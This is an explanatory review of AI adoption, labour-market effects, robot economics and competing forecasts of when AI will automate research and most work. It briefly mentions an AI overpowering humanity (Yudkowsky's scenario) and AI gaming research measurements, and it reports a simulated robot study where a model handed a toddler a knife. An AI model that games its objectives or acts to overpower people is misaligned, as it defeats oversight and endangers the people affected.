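AI adoption also varies widely by industry. In May 2026, Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gave adoption rates of 39.7% for the information sector and 33.9% for finance and insurance, against 19.8% for all firms. At the 2026 pace of growth, the rate for all firms would take a little over two years to reach 39.7%. Adoption is lower in farming, transport and construction, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which uses the national survey.

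Large firms use AI more than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. One reason is that setting up AI has a fixed cost, as Neil Thompson of the MIT study explains in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026). Suppose setup costs $100,000 and AI then saves $2,000 per employee each year. A firm with 1,000 employees recovers the cost in less than three weeks, but a firm with ten needs five years.

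Surveys of workers give higher numbers. In Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. The result also depends on the firms surveyed and the wording of the question. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, over three times the national Census figure for that month.

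None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether AI drafts a few emails or runs a department. Anthropic has estimated that language models could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical work, while the tasks it saw people doing with Claude covered 33%. Including other companies' models would raise the 33%, but probably not to 94%.

Usage records are also a poor guide to which occupations have adopted AI. In Anthropic (2026), a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, managers make up 23% of respondents, but management tasks account for only 4% of sessions, so managers seem to use Claude mostly for other things. Chin and Richmond (2026) find in *Work at the Frontier* that 43.5% of ChatGPT messages about a specific occupation's tasks come from people in a different occupation.

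Records of use and employment are good evidence about AI's economic effects but weak evidence about what AI can do, because slow adoption can hide a rapid gain in capability. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks, firms use it for 5%, and each year they close a tenth of the gap between the two. After a year, use rises to 6.5%. If AI's ability instead leaps to 90% of tasks at the start of that year, use rises to 13.5%. The 70-point leap in ability adds only seven points to use in the first year.

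### Employment in exposed jobs

Call centres show one of the clearest declines in employment. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. If employment would otherwise have kept growing at, say, 3% a year, it is now about 13% below where it would have been.

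Moving work to cheaper countries could explain the decline in rich countries, but it wouldn't by itself lower the world total much. Better websites and older phone menus might lower it. A worldwide total has no comparison group, so we can't use it to separate the effects of these changes from the effect of chatbots. The Philippine industry association says the country's call centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, so the decline hasn't reached every country. Even if AI caused the whole decline, a fall of about 2% a year is gradual.

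The effects are harder to find across the economy. Anthropic estimated how exposed each occupation is to AI by combining a list of occupational tasks, ratings of what language models could do and records of Claude's use. It then compared unemployment in more and less exposed occupations. Programmers and customer service workers were the most exposed. The Decoder reports that unemployment had not risen in exposed occupations, though there were early warning signs among young workers. Hiring may fall before unemployment rises, because a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone.

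Surveys of workers also suggest small effects. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI and 6% said they had landed roles that AI created. But the poll covered only people with jobs, so it missed anyone who had lost one to AI and was still looking. Workers may also not know why an employer let them go.

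OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) suggests why an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want a person, the law may require a person to be accountable, or lower prices may increase demand enough to keep all the workers busy. If AI halves the labour needed for each translation, and the lower price leads customers to order twice as many, employment stays the same.

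### Freelance work

Freelance markets should react sooner than ordinary employment, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can simply not post the job.

In an early study, *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) sorted one platform's job postings into 116 groups of skills and used GPT-4o to classify each skill as one that language models could replace, complement or leave unaffected. After ChatGPT's launch, demand grew only in the groups classified as complemented or unaffected. You would expect this pattern if AI affected demand, and a slump across the whole platform can't explain a difference between groups. However, the result depends on GPT-4o's classifications being sensible.

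Researchers at UCLA have since followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork through about 2.26 million contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. Clients may think AI lets a cheaper freelancer do acceptable work, but more competition among freelancers could also make clients choose on price. Upwork (2026) reports that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year.

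The numbers of new postings look much worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites a count of over 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025 that found declines in 11 of 12 categories. Writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%. Simultaneous automation could produce this pattern, but so could a general slump on Upwork. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, while the whole market fell by 19.1%. Relative to the market, entry-level work shrank by about 13%. Adjusting for the market in this way understates AI's effect if AI caused part of the general decline, and nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

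OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, compares what people ask ChatGPT to do with what clients hire freelancers to do. As AI use grew, demand shifted between kinds of freelance work instead of simply disappearing. Clients asked for AI in more kinds of work and combined tasks in new ways. AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours.

Clients who ask for AI may have bigger, more technical projects to begin with, so the larger budgets don't show that AI makes a project more valuable. Prices for such work may be falling. Huxiu reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while average income per contract fell by 13%. If so, total spending on them rose by about 65%. Both companies also stand to gain from the conclusion that AI and freelancers complement each other.

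Overall, the freelance data show a shift away from some work exposed to AI, but in most categories the work has shrunk, not disappeared. This is consistent with the low automation rates on whole freelance projects, since many clients still need someone to deliver the finished job.

### Robots can do more than they can do cheaply

Language models can spread most easily in office work because software costs little to copy, whereas physical work needs a machine at every site.

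Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34% of all working hours, but most of those tasks only in limited settings. According to a Korean news report on the study, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), Anthropic rated tasks from about 900 occupations and distinguished three kinds of setting: those designed for robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses; and unpredictable ones, such as roads. Robots can do much of the work in driving and warehouses, but little of the work in nursing or general repair, even under controlled conditions.

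The share of job tasks for which robots are cost-competitive with people is far lower, at 0.3%. A robot with a camera can weld, for example, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to reach 10% in 40 years if robot prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 gives as about 3% a year. At that rate, prices would fall by about 70% over the 40 years. The date is very sensitive to this rate. The table shows how long the same reduction would take at other rates, assuming that wages stay the same and the full cost falls in line with robot prices.

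| | Price fall needed | At 3% a year | At 10% a year | At 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of working hours become cost-competitive | 20% | 7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 10% of job tasks become cost-competitive | 70% | 40 years | 12 years | 5.5 years |
| The welder's job becomes cost-competitive | 80% | 53 years | 15 years | 7 years |

Robot prices could fall faster if companies built far more robots, or if better AI let cheaper hardware do the same work. Anthropic also lists capabilities, preferences and regulations as barriers, which lower prices alone wouldn't remove.

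Robots' technical capabilities have also grown gradually. In a typical year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work they could not do before. At that rate, the share of physical work they cannot do would fall from a quarter to about a fifth in ten years.

General-purpose models might break this trend. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not operate a robot dog on its own and got stuck trying to connect to it. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did every task the human teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. They add that this is far from solving robotics.

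Skill with text doesn't reliably carry over to physical settings, either. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested Claude models in six everyday situations, first as text and then through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate is a poor guide to how often models would fail in ordinary use. But the difference between the text and robot results is evidence against the idea that models will become good enough for office work and physical work at the same time.

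### Could one laboratory result put everyone out of work?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He compares AI to electricity, where discovering the principles was only the start. Someone has to turn an invention into useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work.

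Radiology is a good example of the delay. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that there are now over 500 approved AI products for medical imaging and a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories and sign the reports. An ageing population also increased demand for radiologists.

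However, slow adoption of weak systems is little evidence of how quickly firms would adopt systems that could do whole jobs. Each imaging product does only part of a radiologist's work, so a hospital that buys one still needs a radiologist. Firms have also had to redesign jobs around AI's weaknesses and pay people to check its output. They would need to do much less of this for a system that could join a company like a remote employee and do the whole job.

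A sufficiently capable system could do its own setup by connecting itself to a firm's software, moving the records and training the staff. In the earlier example, a firm with ten employees needed five years to recover a setup cost of $100,000. If AI could do the setup for $5,000, the firm would recover the cost in three months. New companies could also start with AI doing most of the work and take customers from older ones that were slow to change.

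This reply seems right about the cost of setting up AI, but other delays would remain. A hospital would still need regulators' approval and a way to know the system was safe, and a builder would still need affordable robots. Narayanan's conclusion is quite plausible for "everyone", since so much work is physical or regulated. It is less convincing for people who work entirely on computers, because none of the delays there has to last for decades.

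Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as AI recursively improving itself, makes future effects look different from past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but still expects no sudden loss of all jobs. Past adoption can't settle whether he is right, because no firm has yet had the chance to adopt an AI that recursively improves itself. It is also weak evidence about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI overpowers humanity whether or not employers have bought it.

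## Forecasts of many tasks being automated at once

Forecasters disagree about when AI will take over most work partly because they are forecasting different events, such as AI being able to do an AI researcher's job or being able to do every job. They also make different assumptions about which tasks AI will do first, which can largely determine whether the transition they forecast looks sudden or gradual.

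### Every task or every occupation?

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI academics about when machines would match or replace human work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports median answers of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable.

These answers conflict. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every task in every occupation. Occupations should then be fully automatable by 2047 at the latest, and possibly earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the extra 69 years, because "automatable" describes what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

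The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap. People may think of writing code when asked about tasks, but of judges or primary school teachers when asked about occupations. Respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about these forecasts. So the survey is poor evidence that jobs will be automated decades after tasks.

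Even consistent answers wouldn't show whether AI will reach human level in most domains at once, because both questions are only about when automation will be complete. Someone who expects AI to take over most tasks in 2046 and someone who expects steady automation from now on could both answer 2047.

The survey's dates are now mostly outdated. By December 2025, a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to distrust very late dates, though 18 months of progress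 can't show how long the last tasks will take to automate.

### Coding first, then research, then everything else

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, makes its assumed order explicit. Its December 2025 model has three stages:

1. AI automates coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's entire programming staff.
2. AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human AI researchers obsolete.
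3. Automated researchers improve AI further. This leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

In the model, an AI qualifies as Top-Expert-Dominating AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and a large technology company's resources. Physical work doesn't count, and employers don't need to have adopted the AI.

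In the version of the model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), one parameter controls whether AI takes over coding tasks more or less all at once as it improves, or leaves a long tail of tasks it still can't do. This parameter plays much the same role as the spread *s* in the bell-curve model.

The model does not treat abilities outside AI research in the same way. It puts Top-Expert-Dominating AI a certain distance above the Superhuman AI Researcher, measured in multiples of the gap between a median researcher and a top one. Law, medicine and accounting share this threshold, so they reach expert level together by assumption. AI Futures Project calls the conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". The model may be useful for forecasting AI research, but its results are not evidence that other fields will reach human level together.

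Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, gives a reason to expect this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026). He thinks that once AI research is automated, limitations such as AI's need for huge amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI able to learn fast from all sorts of experience. This is close to Shah's view that a few missing abilities hold back many kinds of work. A single threshold is a fair simplification if Kokotajlo is right, but some professions could take years longer to automate than others if AI also needs real practice in each kind of work, as Reed thinks.

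### How the dates moved

The August version's simplest forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2 and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. He guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift from AI rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. After adjusting for an unusually strong model, Lifland and colleagues get a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. But employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

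An earlier version relied on METR's time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The August version adds forecasts based on uplift and on AI companies' revenue to address this problem. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the modellers chose many of the inputs themselves and admit they may have been biased.

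*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April. In August, his median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, and Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. For both forecasts, they assumed that nobody would substantially slow development on purpose.

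The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speedup, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

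The simpler extrapolations seem more trustworthy because the filtered forecast relies on the few simulations that were least likely under the model. But several of these extrapolations depend on Anthropic's own reports of how much AI helps, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

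### Cotra on AGI and the physical world

Many people who aren't worried about AI causing human extinction now expect AGI within a few years. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that they also expect AGI to transform the physical world very slowly.

To separate the two beliefs, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would then make each year. At ten years of progress per year, a century of progress would take a decade.

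On the fast view, AI takes months to improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman, then only days, weeks or months to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, this feedback loop also requires automating physical work, including chip production, so the change takes years and some of it is visible before AI can do all the work scientists do. Cotra suspects most sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will make research modestly faster or only keep it from slowing down.

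All three views start with AI that can do the intellectual work of many sciences, so people who agree on that can still disagree by decades about when the world changes.

Cotra also thinks people with the shortest timelines often use a weak definition of AGI, which makes the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence look longer. If AI met a weak definition in 2027 and a strict one in 2032, then became superintelligent in 2033, takeoff would last six years by the weak definition and one year by the strict one.

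Scott Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* covers most of this range. It estimates the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year, given control of resources such as laboratories and factories. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this takes less than two years, 50% less than ten and 75% less than 50.

### Patel's route from mathematics to every field

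Dwarkesh Patel argues for rapid general progress in AI, starting from its success in one field, mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects similarly rapid progress in AI research, because it also has many well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method produces a model that predicts unseen text better.

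Patel concedes that AI has been much better at proving results than at asking deep questions or inventing new theories. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that work. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Going from automating AI research to automating every field depends on better learning methods being general. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that researchers invented the Transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. Reasoning models likewise began with school mathematics and simple programming. Patel therefore expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, making AI generally capable in the way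 people are.

Patel discusses the objection that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measurements that AI can't game, and finding suitable data. He replies that general tests exist, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he worked on, which found that better data explains more of the progress in pretraining than better network designs do. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without being experts in other subjects. That is a good reply for subjects people have written about, but it doesn't address Reed's concern about work that nobody has recorded.

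Patel also says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. His example is that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. So the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 was broad but didn't bring most work to human level. The same amount of progress again would bring it there only if AI is already close enough to human level on the remaining work.

The transition might be abrupt for work done on a computer. The comparisons with human performance suggested that AI reaches human level in easier domains three to five years before harder ones. GPT-3 and GPT-6 are about six years apart, but progress was slower before 2024, so the difference between them equals about four and a half years of progress at the recent pace. If that much progress happened in a single year, it could cover most of the gap between easier and harder domains. However, the estimate of three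 to five years leaves out physical work and is probably too low.

### Erdil's median of 2040

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI research can accelerate so much by itself. In the debate with Kokotajlo, he gives a 10% to 20% chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years, in which AI gets so much better at using a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data that ten years of progress might take six months. He thinks the evidence isn't strong enough for a higher probability, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

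*AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, also includes an argument for a long lag. The Industrial Revolution involved not only extra horsepower but also changes in agriculture, transport, law and finance, and people moving to cities. On this view, very capable AI would similarly be one of many changes needed to transform the economy.

This is a good reason to expect economic change to take time, but a weaker reason to expect AI's abilities to improve slowly. If software improvements alone aren't enough, though, slow economic change would also slow AI progress, because it would depend on the economy producing more chips and AI collecting more data from real work. Patel's fast year would then be much less likely.

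Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam (a large online game shop) and control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

### Which disagreements are real?

Comparing Erdil's 2040 forecast for full automation with Kokotajlo's 2027 forecast for superintelligence exaggerates their disagreement. Full automation may include physical work and the last unusual jobs, whereas Top-Expert-Dominating AI needs to handle only 95% of remote jobs. But they still disagree when forecasting the same event. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep speeding up research without many more chips and much more real data.

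The table also includes Davidson's forecast, the projection from worker ratings and the dates from Epoch AI's four-scale index.

| Forecast | Start point | End point | Interval or date | Assumed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | None | Machines outperform people at every possible task | Median 2047 | None |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | None | All occupations are fully automatable | Median 2116 | None |
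| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate all of them | Median three years | Tasks that need less effective compute come first |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's view in December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 30% under one year, 60% under three | Coding, research taste, then all other fields together |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | November 2026 | AI can automate virtually all remote work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Same as above |
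| Fast view described by Cotra | AI can do all intellectual work in the physical sciences and engineering | Technology centuries ahead of today's | Months for superhuman AI, then days to months | Software first, physical technology afterwards |
| Slow view described by Cotra | Same as above | A world transformed by new technology | Years | Physical automation advances alongside AI research |
| Alexander | AGI | AI could produce a century of progress in a year | Median ten years | None stated |
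| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | About a year to general ability, every field by 2030 | Mathematics, AI research, then every field |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040, about 13 years | No fixed order, many sectors have to change |
| Mertens and colleagues | Models up to August 2025 | Minimally sufficient answers to most text-based work tasks | 88% to 97% success by 2030 | Most job families improve together |
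| Epoch AI's four-scale index | AI passes experts on science questions, 2023 | AI reaches expert level on abstract puzzles, spring 2027 | About four years | Science questions before puzzles |
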